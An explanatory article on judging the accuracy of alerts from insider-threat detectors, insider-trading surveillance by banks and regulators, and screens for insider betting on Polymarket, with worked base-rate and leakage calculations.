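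In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, Young, Memory and colleagues ran the system on eight months of data containing 13 kinds of scenario that its builders had not seen. The best detector kept changing, so the company could not have known in advance which one to trust. An automatic combination of several detectors had an accuracy index between 0.72 and 0.90, always at least 90% of the best single detector's. The most encouraging result came from the rival-company scenario in October, where the best detector ranked a staged user-day 17th out of about 150,000 for one group of conspirators and 13th for the other. An analyst could have reached both groups in an afternoon, but only by choosing the right detector. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (2017) reports similar performance over 16 months, by which time the team was moving the system to operational users.

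### Trials in three companies

The Oxford team took CITD into three multinationals, which it calls A, B and C, and spent about six months on each.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | IT services | Energy | Energy |
| Users in the logs | 4,330 | 19,786 | 33,542 |
| Days of detection | 70 | 57 | 30 |
| Anomaly alerts | 24,951 | 211,654 | 75,213 |
| Known offenders | None | 8 staged | None |

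Company A knew of no past insider incidents. After 30 days of training, CITD raised alerts on 3,284 of the 4,330 users (76%) over 70 days. Nobody linked any alert to an insider. The researchers and Company A's analysts examined only the most extreme alerts and a random sample, so they did not show that every flagged user was innocent. But even if one user in 1,000 had been an offender, at most about four of the 3,284 flagged users would have been offenders.

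The individual cases show how innocent people come to look guilty. The most frequently flagged user raised 54 alerts within two days, covering email, files and USB devices, a pattern that looked like data theft. A's analysts attributed it to an unusual working schedule. The ranking also depended on the length of the training period, which had nothing to do with the employees' conduct. When the researchers lengthened that period from 30 to 60 days, a different person came top, because most of the first person's alerts now fell inside the training period.

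A's fixed rules produced another 10,273 alerts on 1,166 users in 140 days. Many of the email alerts came from the company's own automated addresses. The alerts also exposed a gap in A's monitoring, since the analysts had not noticed that ten users had decrypted more than 10,000 files. All ten were false positives because the files weren't sensitive, and one of the ten had been copying them between hard drives for legitimate reasons. CITD had no record of which files were sensitive.

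Company B tested CITD by having staff act out eight insider attacks, modelled on earlier ones, while appearing to work normally. CITD found one of the eight. That attacker had five high-severity alerts in a day on the measures designed for B's scenarios, and no other user had more than two. CITD could not have found the other seven, because their records were missing from the data B supplied or fell within the training period, when the system was learning to treat all activity as normal. The trial in effect tested only one attack, so it does not show a sensitivity of one in eight. A detector that caught only a tenth of all attacks would pass such a test one time in ten.

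The high number of alerts at A and B was partly deliberate, because the researchers had switched on many more measures than a working system would use. Using only the measures designed for B's scenarios cut its alerts from 211,654 to 21,584, or 378 a day. Erola and colleagues consider around 300 a day reasonable for a company with more than 20,000 employees. Reviewing 300 alerts a day at 20 minutes each would occupy more than 12 analysts full time.

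At company C, CITD raised alerts on 29,492 of 33,542 users, or 88%, in a month. The fixed rules also raised many more alerts than at company A, even with higher thresholds, because C's staff sent more email. The user furthest from the norm had used USB devices, apparently outside office hours. The researchers could not tell whether the logs recorded the employee's local time or that of a server in another country, so the employee may have used the devices during normal working hours. C's analysts thought the alerts were worth investigating, but the company's privacy concerns kept them from giving feedback on individual alerts, so it is not known how many were correct.

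None of the three companies had a usable record of its employees' jobs. CITD had to put everyone in a single role, so its comparison with colleagues never worked as designed. That comparison was the feature most likely to prevent a false alarm about an accountant working late at the end of the tax year.

Before the trials, the researchers and all three companies signed memoranda stating that the results were not evidence of malicious behaviour and could not be used to incriminate any employee. The companies also explained the trials to their personnel departments and the employees' union. This was the right protection for staff, because an untested detector could wrongly implicate them. It also limited the evaluation, because the researchers chose on ethical grounds not to find out whether any flagged person had done something wrong, and so could not calculate precision. Some employers may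 find the rule hard to copy. Agrafiotis, Erola and colleagues warn in *Validating an insider threat detection system* that an organisation may have a legal duty to follow up alerts even during a trial.

That paper describes an earlier test of CITD that, unlike the other trials, included a real insider, who had confessed. The company had 16,000 employees, and in two months of its file-access logs from 2014, the system raised 129,797 alerts on 4,129 people, including the insider. The insider's alerts were only of medium severity, and all 42,420 high-severity alerts were on other employees, so analysts who started with the most severe alerts would have investigated innocent people first. Only the insider raised 12 different alerts in a single day. This pattern is promising, but the researchers chose it already knowing who the insider was, so it needs a second test on another insider.

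### Why published scores look so much better

Many published detectors score above 90% on the CERT data. *A SIEM-Integrated Cybersecurity Prototype for Insider Threat Anomaly Detection* (Mohamed and Arabo, 2025) lists results for more than a dozen earlier systems. One, which uses the language model LLaMA-3, had 90% sensitivity, a 1.07% false positive rate and 90.4% precision. Such figures are hard to reconcile with the trials at A and C, where most of the staff triggered alerts.

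Part of the reason is that roughly one test item in ten was a threat, as the three figures imply. Dividing the 90% detection rate by the 1.07% false positive rate gives a likelihood ratio of about 84. A precision of 90.4% means odds of about 9.4 to 1 after an alert, and dividing 9.4 by 84 gives prior odds of about 0.11. With one threat in 1,000 items, the same detector would have a precision of about 8%, and with one in 10,000, less than 1%.

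The second problem is leakage, which occurs when information from the test gets into the training data. Suppose a simulated thief is active on ten days, and a researcher divides all the user-days at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. About eight of the thief's days go into training. The detector can then recognise the other two from details such as which computer or folders the thief uses, without learning anything about theft. In real use, the thieves it needs to detect would not be in its training data.

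Recent measurements of this effect come from a neighbouring field, network intrusion detection. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares a random division of the data with one that keeps each recording session wholly in training or wholly in testing. With one set of features, random division raised the measured sensitivity from 80% to 94%, but with another it lowered precision from 87% to 73%. When the detector had access to dates, it scored about 99% under both methods, because the dates alone were enough to identify the attacks. Splitting by session would not expose that shortcut, which could also arise in an insider test whose staged attacks all fall in the same fortnight. According to *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), many near-perfect results in network intrusion detection are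 largely artefacts of leakage and similar flaws.

Mohamed and Arabo tested their own detector more strictly, keeping users and time periods separate. On the CERT records of USB use, its accuracy index was 0.949, but its precision was about 70% and its sensitivity about 30%, so it missed more than two-thirds of the threats.

The third problem is that employers investigate people, but detectors score smaller units. Mohamed and Arabo's detector scores short sequences of log entries, and other researchers score single messages or user-days. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent user-days and its errors are independent, an innocent employee has about a 22% chance of at least one false alert over 250 working days. At 1%, the chance is about 92%. In practice, errors cluster on people with unusual jobs, so fewer people are flagged, but some are flagged repeatedly. Company A averaged about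 eight alerts a day per 100 users, and within ten weeks three users in four had triggered at least one.

Language models bring new versions of these problems. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote the test logs, 1% of which showed signs of an insider threat. Sonnet and GPT-4o then searched them, and Sonnet did better on nearly every measure, especially false alarms. Sonnet may be the better detector, but it was tested on logs it had written, which may have given it an advantage. The 1% rate among logs is also 20 to 100 times the rate Greitzer and Ferryman assume among people.

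Flynt's simulated company avoids that problem because a conventional program decides what happens and the language models only write the text. Several of the ten models he tested as detectors tied on their final verdicts but differed about a hundredfold in how many innocent records they flagged. A customer who saw only the verdict scores could have bought the one that flagged the most. The simulation also had only three insiders, so a perfect score means three correct answers. Newer models may do much better, but that would not make up for a test with so few offenders.

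Changing the simulated company can be enough to lower a detector's scores. In *Chimera*, Yu and colleagues (2025) used language-model agents to simulate staff at a technology company, a finance firm and a medical institution. Existing detectors had an average F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1) of 0.83 on the new data, compared with 0.99 on CERT's. A real workforce differs from CERT's simulated one in many more ways than another simulation does.

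### Questions for a vendor

A buyer can put most of these points to a vendor directly.

- **Whose records did you test it on?** If the answer is only CERT or other synthetic data, the false positive rate for real staff is unknown.
- **How many different offenders were in the test, and how many did it catch?** The answer should count people, not records. A detector that catches all of 20 staged insiders very probably has a sensitivity above 86% for attacks of that kind (with 95% confidence). Catching one out of one shows almost nothing.
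- **What share of innocent staff had at least one alert in a month, and in a year?** This must be at the same threshold as the sensitivity.
- **What share of the test cases were threats?** A vendor who doesn't know can supply the precision, sensitivity and false positive rate, and the buyer can work it out as in the LLaMA-3 example.
- **How did you separate training from testing?** They should have split the data by person and by date, and done so before any other processing. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) identifies a common mistake, which is to multiply the rare attack examples first and split afterwards, so that near-copies of the test cases end up in training.
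- **What does it need to know about our staff?** Job roles, time zones and a list of sensitive files were all missing in at least one Oxford trial.

The buyer should then run a pilot in which nobody acts against an employee because of an alert, with a written agreement like Oxford's and legal advice on any duty to follow up. Colleagues can stage attacks, as B's did, but only after the training period, and somebody should check that the records of each attack reached the detector. Greitzer and Ferryman calculate that if one person in 10,000 is a real offender, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, so a pilot without staged attacks may be unable to measure sensitivity.

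To judge the alerts, analysts should review flagged employees mixed with a random selection of unflagged ones, without knowing who was flagged. In a hypothetical example from Greitzer and Ferryman, experts find 24 of 50 flagged people worth a closer look, but only 1 of 50 others. They call the ratio of these two rates, here 24, the enrichment ratio. It is unreliable when the comparison group yields so few cases, since one more would halve it, so the random group should be larger than the flagged group. The ratio also reflects whom analysts consider worth a closer look, not who is guilty.

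Finally, the buyer should compare the number of alerts with the number of people it can investigate properly. If a company of 10,000 can manage 50 careful investigations a year, it can flag at most 0.5% of its staff a year. A detector that flagged 1% of innocent staff each month would use up the year's investigations in about two weeks.

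## Judging alerts in banks, brokers and exchanges

Investigators of insider trading usually know when the secret became public and the share price moved, so they can check who traded beforehand. An employer looking for data thieves seldom knows when a theft took place.

A surveillance team looks for people who traded in the profitable direction during the period before an announcement when someone could already have had the information. It checks whether each trade was large for that person, how close it came to the announcement, how much it earned, and whether the person had a link to anyone who knew. A broker can do this only for its own customers, while a regulator can combine records from the whole market.

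### One takeover, five lists of suspects

Mazzarisi and colleagues, some of whom work for Italy's securities regulator, Consob, give the clearest public account of how such alerts arise. They had anonymised records of every investor's daily trades in 286 Italian stocks between January 2019 and September 2021, covering about 2.25 million investors. Their main example is the takeover bid for IMA, a machinery maker, on 28 July 2020. The share price rose 13% that day to the offer price of €68, so people who had bought in the previous month stood to gain.

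For each investor, the program calculated three measures over that month: the net amount spent on IMA shares, the largest holding reached, and the proportion of the person's trading that was in IMA. It scaled the first two against the person's own highest levels since January. A perfect insider would score 1 on all three by reaching their highest spending and holding since January and trading nothing else. The program sorted investors into seven groups, took the group nearest to that ideal, and dropped anyone who had belonged to it earlier in the year. That left 303 people, 237 of whom had not traded IMA in the preceding months.

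The scaling makes the score independent of wealth, which suits a law that forbids insider trading of any size. But it also gives beginners a perfect score. Somebody who opened an account in July, bought ten IMA shares and traded nothing else would score 1 on every measure. Of the 303 investors flagged, 224 had the top score, so the researchers ranked those 224 by the number of shares they had bought. A company that bought 52,000 shares came first, with an expected profit of €443,947 (52,000 × €68, minus what it had paid). A household that had bought 100 shares came 225th, with a score of 0.99.

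The researchers also looked for insider rings by finding people who buy and sell on the same days more often than chance would explain. *Dimensionality reduction techniques to support insider trading detection* (Ravagnani, Lillo and colleagues, 2024) applies another method to the same takeover. A program compresses each investor's 149-day trading history into 16 numbers, then rebuilds the history from them. A large error in the rebuilt history means the trading was unusual. The program flags net buyers with a large error in the month before the bid. For all but the least active investors, it ignores days on which many other people also had their largest error, because people react to public news together. On 17 April 2020, for example, IMA's price jumped 7.4% and more than 1,300 investors had their largest error.

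| Method | Investors flagged over the IMA bid |
|---|---|
| Grouping by all three measures | 303 |
| Grouping by spending and holding only | 857 |
| Synchronised trading, strict statistical test | 1,662 |
| Synchronised trading, looser statistical test | 0 |
| Rebuilding trading histories | 1,246 |

Only four investors appear on both the list of 303 and the list of 1,662. Mazzarisi and colleagues regard the small overlap as a strength, because the methods are designed to find different things. That is a fair argument for using both to find suspects, but it isn't evidence that most people on either list are guilty. Of the 1,662 investors, 1,635 belonged to one large group, almost all households, whose portfolios the researchers think the same firm probably managed. The looser test found more links between investors and merged them into bigger groups. Buying within those groups was less uniform,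 so none of them met the standard for suspicion. The choice of test, which had nothing to do with anyone's conduct, therefore reduced the number of suspects from 1,662 to none.

Two of the four investors on both lists look like good leads. Both were companies that started buying around the same time before the bid, with expected profits of €277,625 and €241,132.

Neither team could calculate an error rate, because the data did not show who had broken the law. Ravagnani and colleagues find it reassuring that 148 of their 150 highest-ranked IMA investors were also on the list of 857. But both methods used the same trades, so their agreement adds little evidence. For another takeover target, MolMed, only one of the top ten appeared on both lists, which the researchers attribute to the choice of window.

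The window is hard to set. Among the top 500 IMA investors, 46 had bought just before the official window opened, and the grouping method missed them. A tip could easily have reached someone three days earlier than Consob assumed.

Across five takeover bids, the rebuilding method flagged 4,937 of 62,739 trading histories, or 8%, ranging from 6% for the bank UBI to 22% for the small company Panariagroup. *Needles in a haystack* (2025) quotes an estimate that insider trading by company insiders accompanies one in five mergers and acquisitions. At that rate, roughly one of the five bids would have involved insider trading. If ten insiders had traded ahead of it and the method had caught them all, 10 of the 4,937 flagged histories, or 0.2%, would be true positives.

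Consob does not use either method, and the researchers describe both as proofs of concept to support the early stages of an inquiry. A regulator would then look for links between the buyers and the people who knew about the bid. Such links are better evidence because they come from outside the trading record. Suppose 10 of the 1,246 people flagged over IMA were insiders, investigators could trace a link for 6 of them, and 1% of the innocent buyers had one by chance. The list would shrink to 6 insiders and about 12 innocent people, and precision would rise from 0.8% to about a third.

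Links between people need to be judged as carefully as their trades. *Needles in a haystack* proposes connecting company insiders who repeatedly report trades at the same time, because they may be sharing information. But companies allow insiders to trade only within specific windows, so colleagues who obey the rule will often trade together. A link of this kind means little unless the program accounts for those windows.

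### From alerts to cases

Most alerts about insider trading never leave the firm that raised them. In the UK, all firms send their reports to the FCA, and a few lead to an enforcement operation, the FCA's name for a formal investigation that may cover several people or firms. The table combines ION's figures for one European bank with the FCA's figures for the year to March 2026 and its count of reports for 2025.

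| Stage | Number | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Insider-trading alarms at one European bank in a year | 68,719 | |
| Reports the bank made from them | 277 | 1 in 248 alarms |
| Reports the FCA received from all firms, 2025 | 3,806 | |
| Market-abuse operations the FCA opened, 2025/26 | 3 | 1 in 1,269 reports |

Multiplying the two rates gives about one operation for every 315,000 alarms. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because one bank may not be typical and the periods do not match. It is still useful to an analyst opening a new alert.

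*Information on number suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) received by UKFIU* (2025), the FCA's answer to a freedom of information request, describes how staff triage reports before an operation begins. They assess every report, aiming to finish within 30 days. They either close it with no further action or open a preliminary review to gather more information, and they may also pass it to a regulator abroad. In 2024 the FCA took 80 days on average to finish with a report, including any review. On 30 September 2025 it had 71 reviews open and was receiving about 320 reports a month. The FCA did not say how many reviews it opens in a year, so outsiders cannot calculate the share of reports that lead to one.

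In 2025/26 the FCA fined 12 individuals a total of £1.77 million for market abuse, and two people received a combined 11 years in prison for insider dealing and money laundering, according to Financial Planning Today's *FCA issues more investment fraud warnings despite crime crackdown*. Twelve fines for 3,806 reports is one fine per 317 reports, but the fines concern trades from earlier years, and some cases may have begun with a tip or the FCA's own surveillance. The consultancy ACA Group claims in *FCA calls for proactive surveillance and timely STOR submissions* that over 70% of market-abuse investigations start from firms' reports.

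A rate for insider dealing alone is even harder to obtain. The FCA told the law firm Ashurst that 37 of the 376 cases open on 31 July 2025 concerned insider dealing, counting each person and firm separately. In response to a request for a similar breakdown as of 31 October, the FCA said it held no record of current cases by those categories.

National regulators in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) received 5,981 reports in 2024, according to the *Report On Suspicious Transaction and Order Reports (STORs)* (2025) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates those regulators. They sent 2,154 of the reports, or 36%, to authorities in other countries. EU law requires a regulator to pass each report to the authority for the market where the trade took place, so a forwarded report isn't necessarily a strong one. Forwarding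 also means that a report can disappear from one country's statistics and lead to a case in another's.

The same regulators imposed just over 970 administrative sanctions and measures in 2024 under all the securities laws that ESMA oversees, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA publishes second consolidated report on sanctions for 2024*. Even if each had come from a different report made that year, only about 16% of reports would have led to a sanction. The true rate must be much lower, since many sanctions had nothing to do with suspicious trades.

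US regulators, by contrast, search a market-wide record of trading, request data from brokers, and follow up tips and referrals, including those from whistleblowers, according to *Needles in a haystack*. A US conversion rate would therefore have to count the regulators' own searches as well as what firms send them.

The number of reports is a poor guide to the amount of insider trading. British firms made 4,527 reports in 2024, according to ACA Group's *Key Trends and Takeaways from the 2024 FCA STOR Compliance Report*, equal to three-quarters of the total for all 30 EEA countries. The British number has fallen by more than a third since 2018, when it was 5,926 according to MoneyAge's *FCA records fewer suspicious reports during 2019*. Insider-dealing reports fell by 21% in the latest year, according to Hickman & Rose's *Tom Bushnell helps explain 21% drop in insider dealing STORs* (2026).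 In the EEA, insider trading made up 57% of all notifications in 2024, up from at most half in the previous five years. Changes this large may be due as much to what firms look for as to what traders do.

### What an unpursued report means

When the FCA takes no further action on a report, it has not necessarily found that the person is innocent, so the UK figures do not show that more than 99.9% of reports are false positives.

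A firm must report a trade on reasonable suspicion, which is a much lower standard than proof. A regulator then has to show that the trader had inside information and used it. Mazzarisi and colleagues compare direct evidence of this to finding a murderer with the gun just after the shot. An insider who was tipped off in conversation and can point to a favourable newspaper article may never face a case. If insider trading does accompany one takeover in five, three new operations a year are probably far too few to cover it, and some of the closed reports concern real offenders.

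Several reports can also contribute to one case, as they did when the FCA connected Mr Gerrity's trades across different brokers. Money-laundering reports can be combined in a similar way. UK firms send suspicious activity reports to a unit of the National Crime Agency, and the FCA analyses them together with other data. The FCA says this kind of analysis has identified 30 suspected unregistered crypto brokers. A report can help identify such brokers without becoming a case of its own, so the ratio of cases to reports would understate the value of these reports.

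A report can be wrong even if a regulator pursues it. The FCA's *Information on civil and criminal investigations* (2026) says that the regulator does not prejudge the outcome when it opens an operation. Of the 36 operations of all kinds that the FCA closed in 2025/26, 16 ended with no further action. The year before, 42 of 81 did.

A firm can avoid both mistakes by recording why it closed each alert. Suppose analysts close 995 of 1,000 alerts and report five. If they found an innocent explanation for 600 and closed the other 395 for lack of evidence, the share of false positives is between 60% and almost 100%. Counting all 995 closed alerts as false positives would hide that uncertainty.

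Regulators' decisions are too few to judge the quality of a single firm's alerts. Investment firms in the EEA that reported anything in 2024 made about eight notifications each on average, and eight notifications without a resulting case would reveal almost nothing about a firm's alerts. A regulator could learn more by investigating a random sample of a few hundred closed reports as thoroughly as live cases.

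### Learning from past prosecutions

Researchers without access to a regulator's files often use prosecutions as their ground truth. Directors, officers and large shareholders of US companies must report their trades to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within 48 hours, and the filings are public. *A Random Forest approach to detect and identify Unlawful Insider Trading* (Neupane and Griva, 2024) used 9.6 million of them from 2003 to 2022. The researchers compared the filers' names with those of defendants in SEC complaints and labelled 1,992 trades as unlawful. They trained a random forest on those trades and an equal number of others, using 110 facts about each trade and its company, and tested it on a fifth of the trades.

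The best version flagged 0.7% of lawful trades and missed 1.0% of unlawful ones. The paper counts a lawful trade as the "positive" result, so it calls a wrongly flagged lawful trade a false negative. Its abstract gives a weaker best result, with 4.5% of lawful trades flagged and 2% of unlawful ones missed.

Half of the trades in the test were unlawful, but only about one in 4,800 of the 9.6 million filings was labeled unlawful. At the better error rates, the program would flag about 67,000 lawful trades along with 1,970 unlawful ones, so 2.8% of the flagged trades would be unlawful. At the error rates in the abstract, that share would be 0.4%.

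Even those figures depend on questionable labels. The researchers treated two names as a match if they were at least 85% similar. "John Smith" and "Joan Smith" are 90% similar, so an innocent director could be matched to a defendant. They also matched people, not trades, so a defendant's routine share sale could count as unlawful. The data contain only trades that insiders disclosed themselves, so someone who tipped off a brother-in-law or bought through a friend's account would not appear.

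The results also show possible signs of leakage between the training and test data. With 320 trades and 25 facts about each, the program flagged 14% of lawful trades and missed 20% of unlawful ones. With 3,984 trades and the same facts, those rates fell to 1.5% and 2.7%. More examples help a program learn, but the larger set also has more trades by each defendant, and the researchers describe no step to prevent one person's trades from appearing in both training and testing. The program may partly have learned to recognise the defendants and their companies. Earlier detectors for the Chinese market, tested on 320 trades, were right about 70% to 85% of the time, which may be closer to what a buyer should expect on a balanced test.

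Two later papers do not settle the question, because both used the same 1,992 labels and so repeat any errors in them. *An extreme Gradient Boosting (XGBoost) Trees approach* (Neupane and Griva, 2025) reported 97% accuracy with another kind of classifier, and *Detecting and Explaining Unlawful Insider Trading* (2026) added an analysis of causes.

Using only prosecuted cases as labels would bias the results even if every name were correct, because regulators prosecute only the offenders they notice and can prove a case against. In a hypothetical set of 100 insider trades, 40 are large purchases just before takeovers and 60 are small or made through friends. Regulators prosecute 20 of the large purchases and one of the other 60 trades. A program that flags every large purchase and nothing else catches 20 of the 21 labelled trades. Its measured sensitivity is 95%, but its true sensitivity is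 40%. The 20 large purchases that nobody prosecuted count as false positives, although they were insider trades.

Neupane and Griva acknowledge that many unlawful trades probably go unnoticed. Doing without labels does not fully free the Italian methods from this problem, because the researchers modelled them on Consob's reasoning and on cases that had already reached court. Prosecutions are useful for checking that a detector finds the kinds of offence regulators already know about, but they cannot show how many innocent people it flags or how well it would find new kinds.

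Some detectors flag trades without assessing guilt. Zaman, Ohi and colleagues (2026), in *A Clustering-Based Framework for Identifying Suspicious Trading Patterns in Capital Market*, flagged 2.02% of trades as suspicious and then sorted them by rules of thumb. Insider trading accounted for 0.55% of the flagged trades, and 46.83% fitted no category. In a market with a million trades, that would mean about 110 alerts for insider trading and nearly 9,500 that name no offence, which would make it hard for an analyst to clear the people involved.

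### Testing a promise of fewer false positives

Firms at an industry roundtable summarised in Thought Networks' *Expert insights on surveillance in the age of AI* agreed that machine learning had made surveillance more efficient, but said vendors can overestimate the reduction in false positives, with some suggesting 70% to 80%. They also complained that products often performed differently once installed, because vendors had demonstrated them on synthetic or fictitious data.

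A 75% cut in false positives, like the AMF's halving of its alerts, means little without the number of real cases lost, because deleting three alerts in four at random would achieve the same cut. ION's classifier at the European bank did far better than random deletion. It lost only about one reportable alarm in 20 and raised the share of alarms worth reporting from 0.7% to about 7%, but it still left more than 2,400 unproductive alarms a month.

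Checking a few of the closed alarms is not enough to show that the classifier rarely closes reportable ones. Suppose the bank reviews 300 of the 27,400 alarms that the classifier closed in a month and finds none worth reporting. As many as 1% of the closed alarms could still be reportable (with 95% confidence), or 274 a month, which is more than the bank reports in total. To show that it misses fewer than ten a month, the bank would have to review more than 8,000 closed alarms and find none worth reporting.

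Running both systems side by side is more practical. For three months, officers keep reviewing all the old system's alerts without knowing which ones the new system would have closed. At 200 reports a month, the bank would have 600 to compare. If the new system would have closed 30 of them, its loss rate is about 5%, and probably between 3% and 7%. The bank should also test both systems on invented insider trades of the kinds its officers seldom report, because the officers' reports don't include what they miss.

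The FCA's attitude may discourage firms from reducing alerts, even when the reduction is sound. Some firms at the roundtable said that the FCA had begun to query low numbers of alerts for spoofing (placing orders with no intention of trading) and front running (trading ahead of a client's order). The FCA's *Information on S166 notices for RTS 22 transaction reporting* (2025) reports that it also commissions outside reviews of firms with possible surveillance failings. A compliance manager may reasonably prefer a system that produces thousands of useless alerts to one that might prompt questions from the FCA.

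The FCA has grounds for asking about a fall in alerts, because a broken data feed can cause one, as it did at the firm whose insider-dealing rule raised no alerts for more than three years. The firms at the roundtable argued that the number of alerts is a poor measure and that regulators should look at how thoroughly staff investigate them. Before switching to a system that raises fewer alerts, a firm could show the FCA the results of its side-by-side trial, with proof that every feed was working throughout.

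## Judging suspicion of insider betting on prediction markets

On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The price is an estimate of the event's probability, so a contract at 17 cents implies a 17% chance.

Polymarket, one of the most prominent of these markets, settles its trades on a blockchain, a public database. A professor, a journalist or a rival bettor can therefore combine everybody's trades, which only a regulator can do on a stock market. But each trader appears on the blockchain only as a wallet, an address with no name attached, as Yang (2026) explains in *An Empirical Analysis of Arbitrage and Insider Trading on Polymarket NBA Markets*. The blockchain does not show whether a wallet's owner knows anyone in the Pentagon, and such links were the best way to separate insiders from innocent buyers in the takeover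 example.

### A screen of two years of bets

The best-known search of the ledger appeared in March 2026. Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, screened Polymarket's trading from February 2024 to February 2026, which covered more than 93,000 markets and nearly 50,000 wallets. They scored wallet-market pairs, meaning everything that one wallet did in one market, because an insider may know about one event and nothing about others. The score combined five signals:

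- the size of the bet compared with other people's bets
- its size compared with the same wallet's other bets
- the profit
- how close to the event the wallet placed the bet
- how far the wallet bet in only one direction

Suppose a wallet's usual stake is $50, but its owner bets $8,000 on a ceasefire at 15 cents, two hours before the announcement, and collects about $53,000. The wallet would score highly on all five signals. Its owner might be a negotiator's assistant, or a retired diplomat who had read that day's news well.

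The screen flagged 210,718 pairs. The flagged traders won 69.9% of the time, and Mitts and Ofir put their "anomalous" profit at about $143 million. They consider this a lower bound because the screen covered only purchases, left out positions under $500 and could not detect insiders who kept their bets small. They also acknowledge that a winning bet may have been a hedge against a loss elsewhere and some patterns may be coincidences. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts calls the analysis "just a statistical screen".

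The 210,718 pairs cannot all be insiders' bets. They average more than two per market and more than four per wallet, and few people have advance knowledge of four separate events.

### What a 69.9% win rate can show

Mitts and Ofir compared the win rate with chance using a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times to estimate what luck would produce. The actual rate was more than 60 standard deviations higher, partly because there were so many bets. If the 210,718 results were independent, one standard deviation would be about 0.11 percentage points, so 60 would be only about 6.5 points. The test is good evidence against pure luck, but skill and public news can also produce a win rate above chance.

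To estimate the share of insiders, suppose that the flagged bets come from two groups. Insiders always win, and honest bettors win a proportion h of the time. If s is the insiders' share of flagged bets, then:

0.699 = s + (1 − s) × h

s = (0.699 − h) ÷ (1 − h)

| Honest flagged bets that win | Insiders' share if insiders always win | Insiders' share if insiders win 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 50% |
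| 60% | 25% | 33% |
| 65% | 14% | 20% |
| 69.9% | 0% | 0% |

The last column allows for insiders who lose, for example because a general postpones the operation. If honest flagged bets win half the time and insiders never lose, about 84,000 of the pairs are insiders' bets. If honest flagged bets win 69.9% of the time, none of the pairs are. We can't tell from the overall win rate which estimate is right, because nobody has measured h, the rate at which honest flagged bets win.

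h is probably well above 50%, because profit is one of the five signals. Suppose 1,000 honest people bet at even odds, and 500 win. A screen that flags winners about 2.3 times as often as losers, say 21% against 9%, would flag 105 winners and 45 losers, a win rate of 70% with no insiders. Harry Crane, a statistician at Rutgers University, made the same objection in Business Insider's *'Informed' traders on Polymarket netted $143 million in 'anomalous' profit since 2024* (2026), saying that a winning bet got "disproportionately more weight" than an identical losing one. A permutation test corrects for this only if it reruns the whole screen, including the profit signal, on every shuffle.

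Honest people who buy contracts at 70 cents should win about 70% of the time, so whether a win rate is surprising depends on the prices paid.

The top of the ranking also suggests that the screen flags many people who are not insiders. Business Insider reports that most of the 20 highest-ranked trades, with about $16 million in profit, concerned the 2024 US election. Too many voters decide a presidential election for anyone to know the result in advance. Some bettors had built county-by-county models, and Mitts counts their forecasts as non-public information because nobody else had them. For this reason, he and Ofir generally write of "informed" rather than "insider" trading. They kept the election bets to avoid accusations of adjusting the method to get a particular result.

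That is a defensible way to measure informed trading, but if the purpose is to find people who misuse secrets, every good forecaster on the list is a false positive. Good forecasters also keep winning, so repeated wins are weak evidence that a trader repeatedly received inside information. In research reported by The Jerusalem Post, 44% of the accounts that looked skilled in one sample of trades also looked skilled in a separate sample, compared with about 10% in a similar test of mutual funds.

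The same caution applies to a single trader. NPR's *A Polymarket trader made $300,000 betting on Biden's pardons* (2026) reports that the analytics company Bubblemaps traced five well-timed bets on presidential pardons to one person, who made $316,346. Mitts told NPR that the odds of this happening by chance were "virtually zero", but added that the trader might have had the information without being an insider. Ruling out chance also takes care. Polymarket has had about 1.72 million accounts, so a one-in-a-million run of luck should happen to one or two of them, and a search of all the accounts for the most remarkable record will find those people.

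*ForesightFlow* (2026) points out that profit and closeness to the final result are also known only afterwards. A platform can therefore use the screen to choose past trades to investigate, but not to stop a bet.

### Narrowing the search first

Some researchers start with the markets where secrets matter most. Insiders should make up a larger share of the bettors there, so an alert is more likely to be correct, as it was among the criminal suspects in the polygraph example.

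The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a non-profit research group, examined long shots, which it defines as bets of more than $2,500 at 35 cents or less. More than half of the defence-related long shots won, according to The Daily Upside's *Polymarket Polices Insider Trading as Lucrative Military Bets Raise Suspicions*. This is better evidence than the 69.9%, because the group chose these bets by size and price, without using the result, and at those prices at most 35% would be expected to win. If exactly half won, and honest long shots win 35% of the time, insiders placed about 23% of the bets. If honest long shots win only 20% of the time, insiders placed about 38%.

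Those estimates treat each bet as separate evidence, but many bets depended on the same event. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) counts 19 long-shot bets, totalling $164,292, in the hours before the US struck Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. Eight wallets made $1.8 million between them. The bets were on specific days, so a postponement could have made them all lose. The group argues that the operation relied on deception and left no public signal of its timing. That makes inside information a more likely explanation for these wallets than for a typical winner, though it does not show which of the eight had any.

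In *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (August 2026), the Anti-Corruption Data Collective sorted 12,355 wallets that had made long-shot bets. It labelled 556 of them "Orcas", meaning that they bet in few markets, on very few topics, and win more than 75% of their long shots. Chepkova (2026) reports in *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* that 152 of these Orcas were active in military markets and made about $8 million.

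The 75% requirement brings back the problem of choosing people because they won. A wallet that makes two independent long-shot bets at 30 cents has a 9% chance of winning both, while one that makes six has about a 1% chance of winning at least five. The number of lucky people among the 556 therefore depends on how many bets each wallet had placed, and five bets on one air strike count as one piece of luck. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective notes that its category captures most of the egregious cases from earlier press reports. But those cases were also suspicions, and they too stood out because of a few large, very successful bets.

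Innocent people can also copy insiders. The group found that Orcas bet first in markets about major military events, and that large traders and automated accounts followed. Someone who copies a bold bet an hour before a raid will match an insider's timing and direction without knowing anything secret. In *Guessing Games*, the economist Rajiv Sethi explains that a trader could also place a bet that looks like an insider's, wait for copiers to push up the price, and sell at a profit from another wallet. This may be market manipulation, but an investigator looking for a leak would be wasting time.

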